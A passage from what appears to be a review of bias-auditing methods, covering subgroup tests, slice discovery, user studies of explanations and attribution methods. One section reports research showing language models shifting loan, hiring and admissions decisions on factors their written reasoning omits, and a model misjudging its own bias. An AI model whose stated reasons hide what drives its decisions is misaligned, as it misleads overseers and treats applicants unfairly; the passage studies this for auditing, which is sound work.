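1. Draw a sample of the original size from the data, with replacement.
2. For every group, measure how far its gap in this sample exceeds its gap in the original data, with an adjustment for group size.
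3. Keep the largest of these errors.
4. Repeat many times and find the value *t*\* that the largest error stays below in 95% of the samples.

Each group's observed gap, plus or minus a margin based on *t*\*, then gives a limit on its true gap. Because *t*\* allows for the worst error across all groups, all the limits hold at once with about 95% probability in large samples.

When flagging subgroups, they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They applied this to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people in 58 subgroups defined by race, gender and age. The method flagged subgroups whose false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were labelled high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. They set the false discovery rate at 10%, so a court using the list should expect about one flag in ten to be wrong.

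Correcting for multiple tests makes small subgroups harder to assess. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the results in a group of a given size must be before they count as evidence of bias. The loan model refuses 3/8 of applicants overall, so all three applicants in a group of three would be refused by chance 5.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Four refusals out of four would fall below it. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,740 subgroups, the auditor would need 11 refusals out of 11.

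*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the resolution limit as the point at which the uncertainty in a subgroup exceeds the disparity being measured. It also cites evidence that the four-fifths rule can miss real disparities and flag ones that don't exist. If a lender approves two groups at the same 70% rate and an auditor sees 20 applicants from each, the first group will fail the rule by chance 13% of the time. In the loan example, where the true ratio is just below four-fifths, samples of 100 from each group would pass more than 40% of the time.

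The paper's measure counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the confidence interval for a gap runs from 4 to 20 points, the score is 4, and if the interval includes zero, the score is zero. This prevents developers from sacrificing accuracy to repair gaps that are only noise. But a subgroup can score zero because it has too few people, even if the model treats all of them badly.

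Comparing outcomes means comparing different people, and a small subgroup contains few of them. An auditor who can query the model can get around this limit with paired tests, writing as many realistic forms as needed. The auditor can therefore use outcome gaps to shortlist subgroups, then run paired tests on new cases to confirm which differences come from the model. The choice of subgroups still matters. Giannopoulos and colleagues warn that someone can draw the categories in a way that masks a bias.

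### Factors that language models do not mention

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a local explanation that the model itself produces. As with any other local explanation, a reader of just one cannot tell whether an unmentioned factor changes decisions across a group. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such factors. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model rarely gives it as a reason. They use "bias" only descriptively.

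The search needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Sort the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the answers to them, and proposes factors that might affect decisions.
2. For each factor, write two versions of an input, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it. Another model checks the pairs and discards factors whose edits also change something else.
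3. Run the model under study on the original inputs, and drop any factor that it gives as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
4. Run it on the paired versions, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the number at each stage. Drop factors that it cites in more than 30% of the answers where the decision flipped, and those with almost no chance of reaching significance.
5. Report the remaining factors that pass a paired significance test with a Bonferroni correction.

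Let *D*⁺ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the factor, and *D*⁻ the number in which it accepts only the other version. For *n* pairs, the effect size is

Δ = (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻) / *n*,

the difference between the two acceptance rates. McNemar's test uses the statistic (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻)² / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻). A language model can give different answers to the same text, so some flips are random. Random flips should be about equally common in both directions, and a large statistic shows that they are not.

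Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model made three kinds of decision, using 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The search reported 52 unverbalized biases, 23 of them in hiring, 18 in lending and 11 in admissions. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. These are some of the factors, with the share of flipped decisions in which the model cited them:

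| Task and model | Version favoured | Effect (points) | Factor cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | ethnic minority | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | female | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

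In one pair of loan applications, the applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan, and its explanation cited an income inconsistent with his job and possible fraud. When the text described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and its explanation described the same income as strong. Neither explanation mentions ethnicity in the published excerpts, and on its own the refusal could pass as ordinary caution and the approval as ordinary generosity. The pair proves little, because the two decisions might have differed by chance. The evidence of bias comes from 1,490 such pairs, in which the model approved the minority version about 89 more times than the other version.

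All the gender effects favoured women and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities, the same direction that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence. The figure of 52 also counts some biases several times, because the search treated a changed pronoun and a changed first name as separate factors. To examine the effect of Spanish, Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the first stage of the hiring test with other languages. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in four models, while French and German made little difference. This suggests that the models responded to ethnicity and not just to language skills, although none of these results remained significant after the full correction.

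To test the search on known biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain factors, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning wrongly classified the answers as citing the factor. The search correctly filtered out all 40 open biases. In five repeated runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time and a preference for good English in four.

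Two of the paper's statistical interpretations need correcting. It calculates its 95% confidence intervals as if the two versions came from unrelated samples, which makes the intervals too wide for paired data. Its report that only 35 of the 52 biases have intervals that exclude zero is therefore weaker evidence against the other 17 than it seems. The paper also calls its effect sizes lower bounds because its strict tests remove borderline results. This makes the number of biases a lower bound, but the effect sizes could be too high, because strict tests tend to let through estimates that chance has pushed upwards.

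The filter for stated reasons also removes some of the largest effects. In hiring, one model's acceptance rate was 20 points higher for candidates who lived in the target city, and flawless English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in another test. The search reported neither effect because the models' answers mentioned both factors. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three reported biases, partly because its answers mention demographic factors so often. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes the answer mentioned the factor only to dismiss it as irrelevant, but the filter still counts that as citing it. An auditor who wants to find all biases, not just unmentioned ones, should therefore turn the filter off.

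Like other averages, McNemar's test can miss effects that cancel out. If a female name gains 100 applicants a place and loses 100 others theirs, *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ are equal and the search finds nothing. This could happen if a model favoured women for some occupations and men for others. The hiring task covered only one occupation; with several, the auditor would have to run the test within each and correct for the extra tests. The search also cannot find a factor that is missing from the list of proposals, although people can add their own.

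### Biased answers and biased reasoning

Models trained to reason at length do not necessarily mention more of the factors that influence their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but no reasoning training. On loans, the filter removed 97% of the significant factors for both models because the models' answers mentioned those factors, and three unverbalized biases remained for each model.

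*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning that reads as biased is correlated with biased answers. The researchers used BBQ, a collection of 58,492 questions about 11 kinds of social bias. Some questions give no evidence for choosing an answer, such as which of two people committed a crime, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Others contain the evidence. The researchers tested five open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters and used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether each piece of reasoning was biased.

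The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models with biased answers do not always have biased thoughts. However, their measurements probably understate the connection, because they contain two kinds of error that tend to lower a correlation. They counted every wrong answer as biased, even though a model can get a question wrong without following a stereotype, and Llama's judgments also contain errors.

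A further experiment shows that the reasoning does affect the answers. Inserting unbiased reasoning that the same model had written earlier made all five models' answers fairer, and inserting biased reasoning made them worse. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models fairer and others less fair. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore reveal some biases, but finding the kind in the janitor example requires comparing decisions across pairs, because a judge who reads each text separately would have no reason to object to either answer.

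### Slice discovery

In all these searches, somebody has to name a feature or group before testing it. Slice discovery methods look for subgroups on which a model fails, and don't need anyone to name them in advance. An algorithm groups cases on which the model makes many errors into slices, and a person or another model then describes what the cases in each slice have in common.

These methods require the correct answers for comparison with the model's outputs. With labeled photos, for example, they could find that an image classifier often fails on photos taken in snow. The loan model's decisions alone would not be enough to find how it treats the district, because the formula does not establish who deserved a loan. Repayment records would only partly help, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

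*Domino* (2022), one of the best-known methods, uses a model trained on both pictures and text to represent each image as a list of numbers. It then clusters images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways. Because the model represents text the same way, Domino can also find a phrase whose numbers are close to those of each cluster. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outside auditor could use it.

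Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They trained a model to detect objects in photos and recruited 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. Each student saw 12 slices of 20 images each and, for each slice, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly. Some slices came from Domino, some came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of errors. The researchers then collected new images matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the object in general.

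Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students were right about a third of the time even without clustering, which shows how much people can learn from a plain list of mistakes.

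A description can be wrong even when it fits most of the images in a slice. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice from Domino or PlaneSpot matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from those methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms select errors. For example, a slice might contain only pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong. Without the ones it got right, the student cannot tell whether the model does worse on such pictures in general. Similarly, an auditor of the loan model who sees only refused residents might conclude that the lender refuses everyone in the district, when it approves half of them.

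People also interpret the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. They gave three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that let users test a description immediately and show them examples that contradict it. This would make slice discovery more like the search on the loan model, where a suspicion about a group led to a test on new cases.

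Automatic descriptions have another weakness, according to Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*. They usually come from an outside model that has no connection to the classifier's own calculations, so they may name something that the images share but that did not cause the errors. CB-SLICE avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those predictions to choose a label. The method works in three steps:

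1. Change each concept's predicted value in the misclassified cases, and find the concepts that affect the final predictions most.
2. Cluster the misclassified cases by the model's predictions for those concepts.
3. Describe each slice by the concepts whose change would do most to move its cases into another slice.

This ties the description to quantities the network uses, and Konforti and colleagues report that it finds known biases better than earlier methods. But CB-SLICE cannot help an auditor whose model was built in the ordinary way. It also clusters only the model's mistakes, so users still need to check each description on all matching cases, including those the model got right. To save users time, CB-SLICE ranks the slices and gives very small ones a lower score. This filters out noise but can push a small minority group to the bottom of the list.

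## Experiments on whether explanations reveal bias

Readers can overlook or misread clear evidence of bias in an explanation. To find out how often this happens, some researchers show people explanations of a model whose bias the researchers already know, and record what people conclude. Others test whether the scores in an explanation rise and fall with the bias.

### Local and global explanations of the same model

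Dodge and colleagues recruited 160 people online to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data from Broward County, with race as one of its five features. About half of the participants judged this model. The others judged a version trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. The alteration shrank the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67%. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

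| Kind | Style | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Influence | plus or minus signs for the weight of each feature in the model |
| Global | Demographic | for each category, such as an age group, the share of people in the training data with the predicted outcome |
| Local | Sensitivity | the changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction |
| Local | Case-based | the number of identical people in the training data, and the share of them with the predicted outcome |

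Each participant judged six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. The researchers chose two of the six from cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction.

Participants rated the predictions in these race-dependent cases as less fair than the others, and the difference was larger with local explanations. But of the four pairings of a local style with a global one, only sensitivity and influence differed significantly (p = 0.02). The differences between sensitivity and demographic and between case-based and influence were marginal (both p = 0.07), and the paper reports no significant difference between case-based and demographic. The significant pairing is also the cleanest comparison of local and global explanations, because the demographic and case-based styles describe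 the training data rather than the model.

Sensitivity-style explanations told participants outright that a different race would have changed the prediction, so participants did not have to infer the bias. But a third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. A high fairness rating can therefore mean that someone missed the bias or that they saw it and didn't mind.

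Overall, participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, so the explanations conveyed something about its model-wide bias. None of the reported comparisons shows that global explanations conveyed this better than local ones. The researchers also expected the sensitivity style to expose race-dependent cases best in the original model. That effect was not significant at first (p = 0.66) and became significant (p = 0.03) only after they added participants' prior opinions to the analysis and simplified it step by step, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

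Global explanations made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair. Compared with the case-based style, this effect was significant for the influence style (p = 0.01) and marginal for the demographic style (p = 0.10). Many of the participants were judging the biased model, so global explanations may reassure people that a biased model is fair.

Race-dependent cases made up a third of what participants saw but only 23 of about 1,000 cases in the test data. Someone who drew six cases at random would have about a one in eight chance of seeing a race-dependent one. The experiment therefore shows that people recognise an unfair case after someone else has found it. Dodge and colleagues suggest using global explanations to evaluate the model and local ones to scrutinise individual cases, but they did not test the combination.

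### How the display changes perceived bias

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested only local explanations. They had 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each completed one of eleven surveys about a model that used five features, including sex, to recommend whether to approve a loan. On test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. All the surveys used the same seven scenarios. In one, a man and a woman with otherwise identical features got different decisions.

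Six of the surveys, with 438 participants, presented the explanations in existing formats. These are the average scores:

| Format | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Individual curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
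| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), which the researchers attribute to perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias was associated with 2.35 fewer points of trust. After controlling for perceived bias, the researchers found no significant effect of comprehension on trust.

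The comprehension questions were about which features mattered most and in which direction they pushed the decision. Anchors and individual curves scored low partly because these questions favored formats that print a contribution for each feature, which give the answer directly.

Three further experiments each changed one thing and compared the results. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
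|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to the individual curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display of the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

People correctly perceived less bias in the fairer model, but the difference was small given that the less fair model approved men 17 times as often as women. A more complex display reduced perceived bias almost as much without any change to the model, so a lender could make a biased model look fairer by choosing a different chart.

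Participants' perceptions of bias and trust in the model depended more on how they thought it would treat them than on the display. Those who expected to get a loan from the model, or who thought it would be right to refuse them, perceived less bias (by 0.98 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 1.26).

The study also does not show how many people identified the bias correctly. The score for perceived bias counted people who thought the model used unnecessary features or lacked necessary ones, whether or not they thought it disadvantaged women. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age.

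*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped participants recognise that a model was unfair, but the participants' own decisions became less equal between men and women. The paper suggests that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Decisions with the chart were fairer than unaided ones, but only marginally fairer than decisions with the recommendations alone. The researchers had deliberately balanced the recommendations. The bias figures in the charts came from a random number generator, so the study tested how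 people respond to a warning about bias, not whether they can find bias themselves.

### Signals that nobody has mentioned

In the reoffending and loan studies, race or sex was a named feature, so participants knew where to look. A model can also rely on something that nobody has thought to list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem by adding a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. The image models estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

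To check that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these predictions switched to the marked class, they called the model spurious. In a normal model, fewer than 10% switched. They then used three measures to compare explanations:

| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | the spurious model's for an image with the signal, and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | the method can confirm a signal that the auditor already suspects |
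| Cause for concern | the spurious model's and the normal model's, for an image without the signal | an auditor who doesn't know about the signal sees nothing unusual |
| False alarm | the spurious model's and the normal model's, for an image with the signal | the method may cast suspicion on a model that ignores the signal |

The loan model illustrates the second measure. Everyone the lender refuses outside the district has a low income and no steady job, and would get the loan if either answer changed. A lender that ignored the district, with the formula 1 + 4·*I* + 2·*H*, would refuse the same people outside the district and give them the same counterfactual explanations. An auditor who saw only these refusals would have no reason to suspect that the first lender uses the district.

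For saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak and scores above 0.75 are high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
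| | blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Every method highlighted the tag when it was in the image, and none reliably highlighted the blur. Guided backpropagation scored best on the tag, but it failed the randomisation tests, so it would probably outline a tag for any model. The other methods also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that ignored it.

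The scores for cause for concern are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. But scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps were only weakly similar. The difference may have come from the signal or from training the two networks separately. Comparing the maps of two separately trained normal models would help show which.

TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the blur. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so they did not reveal a spurious signal.

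Influence functions also helped reveal the bias only when the test image contained the spurious signal. For those images, more of the training examples that most influenced a spurious model contained the signal too. But spurious models scored better on a common quality check, the share of influential examples that belong to the same class as the test image, so an auditor who relied on this check could become more confident in a faulty model.

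Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
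| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible spurious signals and had TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. No explanation led the uninformed group to reject it, although their median rating was 3 with explanations and 4 without, a difference the paper marks as significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have made these people hesitate. Influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much as the spurious model's, so they did not help people distinguish between the two.

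LIME did better in the husky experiment, but the researchers already knew about the snow and chose photos that would reveal it. An auditor looking for an unknown signal can't choose images that way.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the three measures are hard to interpret. They applied them to artificial heat maps and found that maps of pure noise scored 0.996 for cause for concern, while ideal maps scored 0.991. They proposed testing whether a program can tell from an explanation what kind of model it came from:

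1. Train 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the planted signal.
2. Take explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious model.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 30 models of each kind. Guessing would give 50%.

On one collection of shapes, the classifier was about 99% to 100% accurate with integrated gradients. It was still at least 98% accurate on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class, where the maps showed nothing obvious to a person. On the other collection, its overall accuracy with integrated gradients was 72% to 83%. Across both collections, its accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with extracted concepts.

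Explanations can therefore contain information about a spurious signal that people miss. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, and an auditor with one model and an unknown signal has no such examples. The result is compatible with the failures in the user study. Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether people could use the information.

### From biased predictions to the fairest model

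Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions can identify a model's biased predictions and whether they can rank models by fairness. They applied 16 variants of attribution to language models that detect hate speech, using comments that mention a race, gender or religion.

They measured the bias in one prediction by replacing the words for one group with words for another and recording how much the probability of the predicted class changed. For the explanation, they took the attribution with the largest absolute value among the group words. If attributions reveal bias, the two numbers should rise and fall together. These are some of the correlations for race:

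| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion hides a word and records how the output changes. A word's gradient is a long list of numbers, and the last and fourth rows show results for two ways of summarising it. Taking its length as a vector, which ignores direction, worked much better than taking the mean of the numbers.

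The best methods tracked bias fairly well in BERT, an older and smaller model, but only weakly in Qwen3-4B. The correlations may overstate how well the methods detect bias. Occlusion has a built-in advantage because hiding a group's words is a lot like replacing them. Wang and colleagues also averaged absolute correlations over several sets of comments, so a set in which higher attributions went with less bias would still count in a method's favour. Standard tests of faithfulness did not predict which methods would detect bias best.

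Attributions still did better at detecting bias than asking a language model. When Qwen3-4B was prompted to judge whether racial bias had influenced its own answers, it output "yes" for 86 of 4,000 predictions, and these were less biased than the rest. In the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on group words, replacing those words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 in the other half.

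In a small additional test, people saw explanations of a model's predictions on 48 comments and rated how biased the predictions seemed. Their ratings had a correlation with measured bias of 0.43 for the absolute values of occlusion, 0.12 for the explanations people found easiest to interpret, and −0.08 for the worst method. The test included no ratings made without explanations, so it does not show how much the explanations helped.

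Choosing the fairest model was much less successful. The candidates included seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B, most of them debiased in different ways. The researchers ranked them by the average size of their attributions to group words in validation comments, then compared this ranking with the models' average bias on test comments. As a baseline, they also ranked the models by their bias on the validation comments, which they measured directly by replacing group words.

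No attribution method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the four versions of Qwen3-4B perfectly. Some methods did well in particular cases, such as gradient length for race and religion in BERT. But with only four candidates, a random ranking is perfect one time in 24, so an isolated success is weak evidence that a method works.

This result matters for moving from local to global explanations, because global rankings of Shapley values rely on the same kind of average. The average can fail even when the local scores are informative, because scores from different models may be on different scales. If the lender in the loan model multiplied every score and the threshold by ten, its decisions would not change, but its average attributions would be ten times as large. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, which makes them hard to compare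 across models.

Within each model, differences between groups in average attributions predicted differences in accuracy or error rates no better than chance. Fairness measured directly on the validation comments was no better a predictor, so the failure was not specific to explanations. Attributions can help an auditor decide which of a model's predictions to examine, but this study does not support using their average to measure the model's bias.

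Anyone with a list of group words can also replace them and measure the bias directly, without an explanation. The attributions did have the practical advantage of needing only a short list. For gender, a few pronouns detected bias almost as well as 222 words for each gender. Penalising large attributions to group words during training also reduced several kinds of bias. But attention-based explanations then became much worse at detecting the remaining bias, especially when the penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore not rely on the same explanation method that the developer used for the penalty.

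### The missing comparison

Studies that compare local, global and combined explanations on the same bias-finding task are rare, and none of the experiments described here has a combined condition. The study by Dodge and colleagues comes closest, but its participants rated fairness and did not search for a bias. The GLOBE-CE user study compared two global summaries. Kaufman and colleagues think that combining types of explanation might deepen people's understanding, but leave this to future research. The case for using local and global explanations together therefore rests on worked examples and on separate evidence about each kind.

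A direct test would give people local explanations, global ones, both or neither, and ask them to name the disadvantaged group and describe how the model treats it differently. For the loan model, a correct answer would be that a high income does not help applicants inside the district. Participants would have to choose which cases to inspect, because showing them the unfair ones would give local explanations the same advantage as in the reoffending study. Some participants should also get a model without the bias, so that people who always report bias are not mistaken for good auditors.

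Such a test would need more people than most of these studies had. If half of the participants found the bias with one kind of explanation and 70% found it with both, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Dodge and colleagues had about 20 people for each combination of model and explanation style.
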